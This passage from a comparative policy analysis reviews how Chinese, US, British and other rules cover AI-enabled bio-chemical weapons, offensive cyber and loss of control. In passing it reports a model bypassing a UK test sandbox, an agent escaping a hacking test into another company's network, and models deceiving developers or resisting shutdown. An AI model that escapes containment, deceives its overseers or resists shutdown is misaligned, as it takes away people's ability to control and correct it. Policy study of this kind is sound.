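| Standard on agent safety | Planned; mandatory once in force | Depends on the final text |

The generative AI measures prohibit content that endangers national security or promotes terrorism or extremism, along with other illegal material. Instructions for a nerve agent, written for an extremist group, would probably breach that ban. Like other bans on illegal content, though, it probably doesn't cover ordinary chemistry advice that helps a poisoner. Coverage of bio-chemical misuse is therefore indirect and open to dispute, as is coverage of malicious code. The ban doesn't cover loss of control, because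 a model can copy itself to another server without generating any illegal text. The measures also exempt models that a developer doesn't offer to the public, and a loss of control could begin with one of those.

Named risks are most likely to gain legal force through standards. Mandatory national standards have numbers beginning with "GB", recommended ones with "GB/T", and guidance with "GB/Z". In February 2024, TC260 published a technical document setting out basic security requirements for generative AI services. In it, TC260 asked providers to pay attention to models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and to the use of AI for writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. The document covered all three risks directly, months before version 1.0 of the framework, but TC260 asked only for attention and set no test. A newer standard on identities for AI agents, which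 OhmyNews cites, has a GB/Z number and is also guidance.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has an article on AI that commits the state to better risk monitoring, assessment and oversight. The article names no extreme risk, and a developer that never tested its model for hacking ability would not breach it, because its commitments apply to the state. The law's ordinary network security duties can still apply to the developer. In September 2025, a draft of the amendments raised the maximum fine for companies to 10 million yuan, according to Mondaq's *Data Newsletter| Cybersecurity Law Revision Progresses With Expected Hike In Penalties*.

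Separate measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect in November 2025. Operators of critical infrastructure must report an incident within one hour, central and state government departments within two, and other network operators within four. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network, the hospital would have to report the intrusion whether or not a person had directed the agent. The measures therefore cover offensive cyber indirectly, cover loss of control only when it causes a network incident, and would not require a report if a model helped someone make a toxin.

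Emergency planning for AI is less developed. The national emergency plan, as revised in 2025, mentions AI safety only in general terms. TC260 has called for AI emergency plans and drills since version 1.0, and in version 3.0 it again calls for a system of monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

Interim measures on human-like AI services took effect in mid-July 2026, according to *网信产业动态周报* (工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心, 2026), a bulletin from a Chinese research centre for industrial control security. The obvious dangers of services that imitate people are emotional dependence and manipulation. A provider could probably address both without considering weapons risks or whether the system can be shut down.

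### Newer rules on agents

In a May 2026 text, the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry jointly listed "operational loss of control" as a security risk of AI agents. This is the clearest challenge to the division between guidance that names risks and binding rules that don't. Developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent, and users should keep the final say over its autonomous decisions. "Operational loss of control" might refer to an agent that evades its operator or to one that malfunctions. Since the required measures would apply to both, coverage of loss of control is arguably direct.

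It is harder to tell whether the text is legally binding. The Straits Times calls it "joint guidelines", while Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* also calls it "rules" that require developers to act. If a regulator could penalise a developer for ignoring it, China would already have a binding text that names loss of control. If not, it is non-binding guidance like TC260's framework, though with more authority because three government bodies issued it.

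A mandatory standard would remove that doubt. In July 2026, China's standards administration approved a plan for a mandatory standard on basic safety requirements for agent applications, according to a later issue of the same bulletin. Brian Tse, who heads the research group Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world. The standard isn't in force, and it is unclear from its title whether it will cover agents that resist shutdown or only those with the wrong permissions.

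A general AI law is further off. The State Council announced one in 2023, but later legislative plans were vaguer, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. At the end of July 2026, a spokesman for the economic planning agency promised to speed up the legislation. The legal scholar Zhou Hui has proposed that, after passing such a law, China should give the State Council power to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. He acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive law.

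### Differences within China

Chinese institutions don't all emphasise the same extreme risks. In November 2025, the State Council Information Office published a white paper on arms control that describes the risks of combining AI with dual-use chemicals (those with both civilian and military uses) as "increasingly prominent". The paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues don't mention dangers from AI.

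Beijing is probably worried about AI and biological weapons as well as AI and chemical ones, although the white paper raises only the chemical risk. TC260 had named both two months earlier. AI Safety in China suggests that the white paper singled out chemical weapons because the government wanted to draw attention to a workshop on AI and chemical safety that it had hosted with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

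CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry, published a 58-page report in the same month. In it, CAICT accepts that advanced AI could escape human control but gives the risk "medium-low" priority. It bases priority on the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology, and rates loss of control very high on severity but low on the other two. It still calls for long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

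CAICT's ranking could be consistent with TC260's rubric, which has no separate factor for likelihood. An unlikely disaster could receive the rubric's highest grade and still rank low among CAICT's next priorities. CAICT's ranking also predates the incidents of July 2026, which may have made its low estimate of near-term likelihood harder to defend.

CAICT took offensive cyber more seriously and tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. It rated nine as medium risk and two as high risk. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of the outputs could cause real harm without changes. The report doesn't discuss CBRN risks, although CAICT's president had previously stressed their importance in public.

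Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory and two other institutions reached a less alarming conclusion about cyber risk at around the same time. They tested seven leading models against more realistic networks and found that none could get past real defences such as web application firewalls. That finding covers only models from 2025. In August 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 bypassed a sandbox that the UK AI Security Institute was using to test it, according to The Straits Times.

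Political leaders have since emphasized human control more. At the World Internet Conference in November 2025, an expert report named cyberattacks, weapons misuse and loss of control, but official accounts of the main sessions did not address AI safety. In July 2026, Xi Jinping said in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". The speech creates no duty for developers, but it may help explain why agencies are now drafting rules on AI agents.

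### A framework from outside government

The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, published in July 2025 by Concordia AI and the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, is the Chinese text closest in form to the safety policies of Western AI companies. It directly covers cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control, but it has no official status and should be recorded as non-governmental guidance.

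It relies mainly on two thresholds for each risk. A "yellow line" is an early warning, and a model that crosses it needs stronger safeguards and a more controlled release. A "red line" marks a danger the authors consider intolerable, and a developer whose model crosses it should suspend development or deployment. TC260's grades depend partly on where and how widely people use a system, while these lines depend more on what a model can do and who might exploit it, so they suit general-purpose chatbots better. No regulator enforces them, and a developer whose model crossed a red line would decide for itself whether to stop.

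## The United States: catastrophic risks defined in state law, voluntary federal measures

The United States has no federal statute that governs how AI developers handle extreme risks. Presidents have issued executive orders and policy plans on the subject, most of which rely on developers' voluntary cooperation. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that name all three extreme risks and allow the state to fine large developers.

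### Federal texts from 2023 to 2026

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) covered all three risks directly. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by its ability to perform tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition's three examples were making it much easier for non-experts to develop or use CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyber operations by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and evading human control through deception or obfuscation.

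A reporting requirement elsewhere in the order relied on this definition, which imposed no duty by itself. Companies developing such models had to tell the government about their training runs, security measures and red-team results, but they didn't have to reduce any danger the tests revealed. Until officials set technical criteria, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. According to Lewis Brisbois' *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* (2026), the Trump administration revoked the order on its first day in office.

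The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* in July 2024. It lists twelve risks, including "CBRN information or capabilities". Offensive cyber appears under "information security", along with attacks on AI systems, so a coder who read only the heading could easily miss it. NIST suggests that developers plan regular tests for CBRN and offensive cyber capabilities before they build highly capable models.

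NIST's profile doesn't name loss of control, because NIST left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. But it recommends mechanisms for deactivating a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. A developer whose model resisted shutdown would fall short of that recommendation, so the profile covers loss of control indirectly. The profile is voluntary.

In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration names cyberattacks and CBRN weapons as national security risks and recommends that federal agencies evaluate frontier models for them. The plan addresses loss of control only indirectly, by recommending funding for research on AI "interpretability, control, and robustness". The study of 684 federal documents found a similar emphasis. The plan gives tasks to agencies but creates no duties for developers. Its firmest proposal on biological weapons would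 require federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers.

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. CSIS reports that the White House then briefly considered having the government review the most capable models before release. The resulting Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 is voluntary for developers. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) repeats Trump's opposition to "overly burdensome regulation". *White House Issues Executive Order on AI and Cybersecurity* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes the order as a compromise that stops short of mandatory licensing.

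According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to decide what level of capability makes a model a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners.

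Because the threshold depends on cyber capabilities, a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not meet it. Separate agreements may partly fill this gap. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI have agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, assess the national security implications of their models before release.

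The federal government has also used its older export control powers. According to CSIS, it issued a directive on 12 June 2026 that blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Export controls can thus quickly restrict access to a particular model, but restricting access is different from requiring developers to test their models for particular dangers.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These procedures do not show whether the accord names any of the three risks.

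| Federal text | Bio-chemical misuse | Offensive cyber | Loss of control | Force on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Direct | Direct | Direct | Required reports; revoked in 2025 |
| NIST profile (2024) | Direct | Direct | Indirect | Voluntary |
| AI Action Plan (2025) | Direct | Direct | Research only | None |
| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Not part of the threshold | Direct | Not part of the threshold | Voluntary |
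| White House accord (2026) | Coverage uncertain | Coverage uncertain | Coverage uncertain | Voluntary |

### How the states define catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define "catastrophic risk" in almost identical words. New York rewrote its act to match California's after Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the original lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois then adopted the same template.

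The definition appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the Californian act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. In each, a frontier model must do at least one of the following:

- provide expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
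- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The statutes also require a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Exceeding either limit is enough because the statutes use "or", although CSIS's summary joins the two limits with "and".

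An incident in which a nerve agent killed 10 people and seriously injured 45 would exceed the limit, because deaths and serious injuries count together. Two cyberattacks that each destroyed $600 million of property would not exceed it, even if the same model carried out both, because the statutes count each incident separately. Property can be intangible, but a fall in a company's share value doesn't count as damage.

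These limits describe possible harm, so a developer has to consider before anyone has died whether its model could help kill more than 50 people.

The statutes also exclude some risks that would otherwise qualify, including those from lawful activities of the federal government and from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The exclusion for public information would probably cover a chatbot that only repeated a published recipe for a toxin, but probably not one that worked out why a novice's synthesis kept failing, because no public source addresses that novice's specific problems.

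The condition about human oversight greatly narrows the coverage of cyberattacks. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), METR's guide for laboratory staff, accurately summarises the cyber provision as "autonomous cyberattacks". If a criminal directed a model through every step of an attack on a power grid, this part of the definition would not cover the attack, however much damage it caused.

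In the largely automated intrusion disclosed in November 2025, the attacker still stepped in at critical points. A court might well consider those interventions "meaningful" supervision. If so, an attack run the same way could cause more than $1 billion of damage without meeting the definition.

California's legislature used broader language in its findings, which explain why it passed the act and mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control". The findings could support a demanding reading of "meaningful", but they create no duty to assess how a model might help a human hacker.

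The operative text of all three state laws therefore directly covers bio-chemical misuse and loss of control, but it directly covers offensive cyber activity only when nobody is properly supervising the model. The federal scheme of June 2026 covers cyber more broadly because it measures cyber capabilities regardless of who directs the model, but developers can decline to take part.

### Duties attached to the definition

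A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces catastrophic risks and uses outside assessors. It must also cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The duty to manage loss of control can therefore apply to a model the developer never releases.

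A framework that omitted chemical weapons would probably breach these laws, because frameworks must address catastrophic risks as the laws define them. However, each developer sets its own thresholds, and none of the three laws bans the release of a model that exceeds them. The state can seek a penalty if a company releases a dangerous model after promising in its framework to withhold it, but a company that made no such promise would not face a penalty on that ground. CSIS notes that an earlier version of the RAISE Act would have required developers to withhold high-risk models, but New York removed the provision.

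The states' laws also differ in wording and supervision. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. The New York office that will supervise the law can consider adding reporting requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies a mandatory independent audit as one of Illinois's main additions. The auditor will check whether a company has complied with the law's framework and transparency requirements, so a company with high thresholds for chemical weapons risk could still pass if it had followed its own framework.

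The duty to report a "critical safety incident" covers some events that haven't harmed anyone. A developer must report when a model deceives it to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if the behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The duty doesn't apply when the deception occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Other incidents generally have to be reported only if they cause harm, such as an injury caused by loss of control.

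In July 2026, an agent broke out of a hacking test and into another company's network. If an agent deceived its developer to get out, the developer might have to report the incident, because a hacking test isn't necessarily designed to elicit deception. If the agent used an internet connection that someone had left open, the developer probably wouldn't have to report it, unless the agent injured someone or caused harm on a catastrophic scale.

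### When the laws take effect

California's law is the only one of the three in force until the end of 2026. CSIS says SB 53 would apply from January 2027, but Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives 1 January 2026, and Kodama and Chen also treat the law as in force that month. The statute supports the earlier date. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it has no clause delaying when its duties begin. Under California's constitution, an ordinary law signed then takes effect the following January. The 2027 dates in the text are deadlines for state bodies to produce reports.

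The RAISE Act was originally due to take effect 90 days after becoming law, but the amendments moved the date to 1 January 2027.

The Illinois law takes effect in stages. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the general effective date. From then, large developers must file a disclosure statement about their ownership and contacts before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The audit requirement and the duty to publish and follow a framework begin a year later. The incident-reporting section has no later date, so developers will apparently have to report catastrophic incidents a year before the state requires them to have a plan for preventing such incidents.

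| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General effective date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Framework duty | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

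Federal law could still displace all three state laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override them. A bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. CSIS reports that the bill's section on frontier AI uses the same basic measures as the state laws. The effect on coverage would therefore depend on whether Congress also copied the definition of catastrophic risk. If Congress kept the duty to publish a framework but left out the three named routes to harm, developers would have more freedom to decide which risks to address.

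### The CSIS comparison of nine frameworks

In an analysis that runs to June 2026, CSIS compared six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU Code, AI companies' commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, and a model framework that Anthropic proposed to legislators. The six bills were SB 53, SB 315, RAISE, pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. CSIS recorded which measures each framework included, whom it applied to, which models and risks it covered, and how much harm counted as catastrophic.

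All six bills cover CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes that an AI system commits with little human control. CSIS calls these the "nucleus" of the risks that US legislators commonly accept. SB 53 was the first to add loss of control, followed by the Massachusetts and Illinois bills and the amended RAISE Act. Michigan's bill had not added it.

CSIS doesn't count loss of control among the risks SB 1047 names, but the bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. This "kill switch" was one of its most controversial provisions, and SB 53 and the other newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York leave it out. Counting only named risks would therefore show coverage of loss of control growing between SB 1047 and SB 53, even though legislators had dropped an important measure against it.

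CSIS concludes that the EU covers more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any current US state law. Its finding on models is persuasive because the EU's main compute threshold is a tenth of California's. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026 and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The EU's strictest rules would cover all of these, while the compute test in the state laws would cover only the first three.

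Those three are Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. The count is probably too low, since it leaves out Mythos, whose hacking abilities led the White House to consider reviewing models before release. Outsiders often have to estimate training compute, and a missing estimate doesn't exempt a developer from the law.

The comparison of harms is less exact because CSIS compares the US bills' definition of catastrophic risk, with its minimum of 50 or 100 deaths, with the EU definition of a serious incident, which includes a single death. The US definition covers risks that developers must assess in advance, while the EU definition covers incidents they must report afterwards. SB 53's "critical safety incident", which includes loss of control that injures one person, would be a closer match for the EU definition. The EU definition is still broader, but by less than the comparison with 50 deaths suggests.

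The overview also differs from the state statutes on some details. It lists Illinois's usual reporting deadline as 15 days, but the enacted deadline is 72 hours. It also treats SB 53 as covering only companies with revenue above $500 million, although some of the act's duties apply to smaller companies.

### Models and developers below the size limits

The laws cover the named risks only for models and developers that meet size thresholds. All three define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois threshold matches the one in Executive Order 14110. A "large" developer has trained, or begun to train, such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the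 previous calendar year.

| Training compute | Developer's revenue | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²⁶ operations | Any | No framework or incident report for that model |
| More than 10²⁶ | Up to $500 million | Basic transparency report, incident reports, no materially misleading claims about catastrophic risk |
| More than 10²⁶ | More than $500 million | All of these, plus a safety framework and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments |

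Under SB 53, a well-funded start-up with $100 million in sales that trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations has no duty to write a framework that covers nerve agents. If someone then used the model to help kill 60 people with a nerve agent, the start-up would have to report the incident. Failing to report it would break the law, but SB 53 sets civil penalties only for large developers. New York's main penalties also apply only to large developers, as did those in an earlier version of the Illinois bill, published by the Illinois General Assembly.

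These acts cover models below the compute threshold even less. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and it gives expert help with a chemical weapon. Even if hundreds of people could die, the danger would not meet the main definition of catastrophic risk, because that definition requires a frontier model. This is true even for the largest AI companies, whose frameworks have to cover only their frontier models. Criminal law and other general laws would still apply, but the acts would not require anyone to test the model for chemical weapons risk before release.

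The state laws also exclude specialised biological tools. Executive Order 14110 set a compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences that was a thousand times lower than its general threshold. The states adopted only the general threshold. They also require a frontier model to have broad training data and a wide range of uses, so a program that only designs proteins would not qualify, regardless of its training compute.

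Lawmakers have tried to cover smaller models. According to CSIS, an early version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, probably because of DeepSeek-R1, a powerful Chinese model that reportedly cost about $6 million. New York later removed that provision. CSIS considers distillation too narrow a criterion, because developers might find other ways to make small models powerful. Michigan's bill instead covers a model that cost more than $5 million if its developer has spent more than $100 million on computing for its models in the previous 12 months.

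California's leaders knew about this limitation. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". In SB 53, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future, which might require another law. However, the minimum size thresholds spare small companies the cost of compliance and let a state concentrate on a few developers.

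SB 53's whistleblower rules make one exception to the compute limit. Their definition of catastrophic risk covers any foundation model, so a safety employee at a frontier developer is legally protected from retaliation for reporting a serious danger from one of the company's smaller models. SB 53 doesn't give this protection to employees of companies that have never begun training a frontier model.

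From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the size limits. It cannot change them itself.

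## The United Kingdom and other states without a frontier developer regime

The British government tests advanced AI models for their ability to help with weapons, carry out cyberattacks and escape human control. No British statute requires developers to run such tests themselves or to act on the results. Many other states also place few binding duties on the companies that build the most capable models, though they have published guidance, strategies and draft laws on AI.

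### How British texts name the risks

The UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper written for the summit that produced the Bletchley Declaration, has a section on each of the three extreme risks. It classes cyber and "dual use science" (research that could also help weapons makers) as misuse, and puts loss of control under its own heading. It describes two routes to losing control. People could hand over more and more control to systems whose goals differ from theirs, or future systems could actively reduce human control.

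The paper covers extreme risks directly, but it has no legal force and states that it isn't government policy. Schwab and colleagues' test would exclude it because it only describes risks and doesn't tell anyone to do anything. The paper also leaves out powerful narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and checks whether their safeguards hold. It also runs "human uplift" tests, which measure how much a model adds to what a person could already do. For example, testers might compare novices who plan a toxin synthesis with a chatbot's help to novices who have only a search engine. This is probably the most useful kind of evidence on bio-chemical misuse, because it addresses the objection that the information was available anyway. Yet Schwab and colleagues found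 uplift tests in only two of the 136 evaluation provisions they collected, one in AISI's published approach to evaluations and the other in the EU's Code of Practice.

AISI has no statutory mandate, and companies choose which models to submit. If its testers found that a model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, they could tell the developer and publish the finding, but they couldn't delay the release.

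Other British texts mostly give tasks to the state. The UK has ten provisions under which public authorities assess systemic risks from AI, a third of all such provisions in the twenty jurisdictions. British texts also name more kinds of risk than those of any other jurisdiction outside the EU, but only in recommendations and only where the government does the monitoring.

### What older British law covers

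Three groups of statutes reach parts of the extreme risks without having been written for them.

The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to knowingly gain unauthorised access to a computer, whatever tools the intruder uses. It is also a crime under the Act to supply a program believing that someone is likely to use it for such an offence. A company that sold a model built for breaking into networks could be guilty of the supply offence. A general-purpose model has so many lawful uses that a prosecutor would probably struggle to prove that its supplier held the necessary belief. The supply offence also gives developers no reason to test for hacking ability, because a developer that never tested its model would have less basis for a belief about that ability.

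The Biological Weapons Act 1974 and the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 forbid developing, producing or possessing these weapons. Someone who makes a nerve agent with a chatbot's help commits the same crime as someone who makes one from a textbook. The chatbot's developer probably commits no crime, because liability for assisting a crime generally depends on what the helper intended or believed.

The Online Safety Act 2023 imposes duties on search services and services on which users share content. A platform might have to remove a user's post containing weapons instructions if the post was illegal. A chatbot may also come under the act if it works as one of these services, but the duties would still concern illegal content, and much of the information needed to poison someone is lawful.

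None of these laws does much about loss of control. If an agent leaves its test environment and enters a company's network without being instructed to, there may be nobody who knew the access was unauthorised, and so nobody to prosecute.

| British text | Bio-chemical misuse | Offensive cyber | Loss of control | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 discussion paper | Direct | Direct | Direct | Nobody |
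| Weapons acts of 1974 and 1996 | Indirect | Absent | Absent | Anyone, but in practice the user |
| Computer Misuse Act 1990 | Absent | Indirect | Absent | Anyone, but in practice the user |
| Online Safety Act 2023 | Indirect, for illegal content | Indirect, for illegal content | Absent | Online services |

Schwab and colleagues, whose dataset excludes most older law of this kind, also found that British law on general-purpose AI focuses more on users than on providers. They counted 44 British provisions, of which 12 are binding. All 12 are in the Online Safety Act and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none places a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model.

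In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights argues that powerful developers are too free to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems, although those businesses are often less able to identify the risks. British regulators are also organised by sector or by type of harm. According to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, at least 13 of them have remits that relate to AI, but none is dedicated to it. For example, no regulator supervises the model behind a bank's chatbot, even though the bank itself answers to a financial regulator.

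In May 2026, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience that fits this pattern. It isn't a statute, but Schwab and colleagues class it as enforceable guidance because the regulators behind it already supervise the firms concerned. A bank that ignored the statement could expect questions from those regulators, but a company whose model made an attack possible could not.

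### Proposals for a bill

The Labour government came to power with a manifesto commitment on the safe development of frontier models. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a committee witness said the consultation on the promised bill was running late and quoted the government's description of the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness objected that such a narrow bill would do nothing about systems such as ChatGPT. That limit matters less for extreme risks, because the most capable new models are their most likely source.

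On 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a single regulator. In its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the committee complained that regulators can't test AI systems before release or block the release of those that pose unacceptable risks. It proposed heavier obligations for riskier systems and models. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the 20 recommendations include due diligence duties on developers as well as deployers.

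The committee's main concerns were discrimination, privacy and people's ability to obtain a remedy. A bill along these lines could create a general duty broad enough to cover chemical weapons or loss of control without naming either.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published two months later by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, was a second call and came closer to covering the extreme risks. It lists ten gaps in British safeguards. Several bear directly on loss of control, including the lack of enforceable rules on containment and on models that companies use only internally, and the lack of any duty to report incidents. Another gap is the lack of safeguards for irreversible releases, which matters when a model that anyone can download contains weapons knowledge.

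According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wants legislation in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from AISI. The regulator could pause dangerous training, prohibit deployment and suspend services. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, using technical evidence from AISI, whereas under the EU Code and the American state laws each developer sets its own thresholds.

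The UK government has responded mainly with funding and preparation. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced a package of measures on 12 October. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the legislative part of the package as "tweaks". The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that, later that month, the government promised AISI another £120 million and set aside £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats. This funding increases what the state can find out but does not change developers' obligations.

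Political interest rose sharply after a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry in late November. According to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham spoke of "huge risks" from frontier models and said he would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to discuss them. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* reports that he has committed to pushing for major safeguards before the G20 summit in November 2027, but does not mention a bill.

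### The count across twenty jurisdictions

The study by Schwab and colleagues shows how common the British pattern is. They call their twenty jurisdictions "AI middle-powers" because none hosts a developer that has trained a model above California's compute threshold. The UK's inclusion is debatable because Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, although its parent company is American.

According to the paper's abstract, sixteen jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the study's four governance areas, which range from risk assessment to incident reporting. The figure in the conclusion is fifteen. Taiwan may account for the difference, because it is listed as having evaluation provisions in the paper's overview table but as having none in the text. Both counts include Chile, whose only instrument is a bill that has been before the legislature since 2024.

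Only 85 of the 382 provisions (22 per cent) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil has 18, together more than half, while ten jurisdictions have none. Many of Brazil's binding provisions cover either the courts' own use of AI or synthetic material in election campaigns, so a binding provision may have nothing to do with extreme risks.

The 127 prohibitions in the dataset differ in what they forbid:

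- 90 forbid a use, such as making sexual images of children;
- 24 forbid a capability, whatever anyone does with it;
- 13 forbid a harmful outcome.

Bans on uses outnumber bans on capabilities by nearly four to one. About half of the bans on uses are binding, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities. For extreme risks, the emphasis should be on capabilities, because a regulator can test for a capability before a model is released but can enforce a ban on a use only after someone has broken it. None of the prohibitions sets a capability level above which it applies. The strictest bans are also the least likely to specify a way to detect breaches, and 27 of the 39 absolute prohibitions specify none.

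The figures for CBRN weapons and loss of control are thinner still.

| | CBRN | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-assessment provisions that name it | 11 | 11 |
| Of these, specifically before release | 6 (five EU, one Singapore) | 5 (all EU) |
| Of these, carried out by public authorities | 3 | 4 |
| Prohibitions | 1 | Several, nearly three-quarters of them Emirati |

Outside the EU, only one provision covers pre-release assessment of CBRN risks specifically, and it is voluntary. No provision does so for loss of control. Where public authorities assess risks, they do so after release or at no fixed stage, and developers have no matching duty.

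The row on prohibitions would be misleading as a ranking because it includes non-binding provisions. The United Arab Emirates appears to lead the world in banning loss of control, but its ethics principles, which address systems that autonomously hurt or deceive people, are non-binding. New South Wales takes a more practical approach in its 2026 assessment framework, which the state's own agencies must use to check whether a system resists shutdown or shows signs of deception, collusion or self-preservation. The framework contains three of the four provisions in the dataset that call for tests of whether people can control a system. India's guidelines contain the fourth.

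The abstract also claims that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but the body of the paper lists six binding evaluation provisions, two of which apply to the company that built the model (Article 55 of the EU AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act). The Korean duties fall on "AI business operators", which include deployers as well as developers, and this may be why the abstract leaves them out. It is safer to say that the EU has the only binding evaluation duty written specifically for developers of general-purpose models.

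Two features of the method probably favour the EU. The researchers built their framework partly from the AI Act, as they acknowledge, so the EU was likely to fit it best. They also left out defence and national security, so the comparison may miss other states' rules on weapons and cyber operations.

### South Korea, Japan and Singapore

These three states are neighbours in most accounts of Asian AI policy, but they have chosen very different instruments.

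South Korea's Framework Act, often called the AI Basic Act, most closely resembles the EU's model. It requires AI businesses across the whole economy to assess and manage risk. The act names none of the three extreme risks, but Schwab and colleagues find that it addresses critical infrastructure and public health as well as risk in general. A provider that ignored the possibility that its model could help disable a power grid or make a toxin would probably be in breach, so the act covers both risks indirectly. Whether it covers loss of control is open to dispute, because a provider might argue that a model that resists shutdown has not yet threatened infrastructure or public health.

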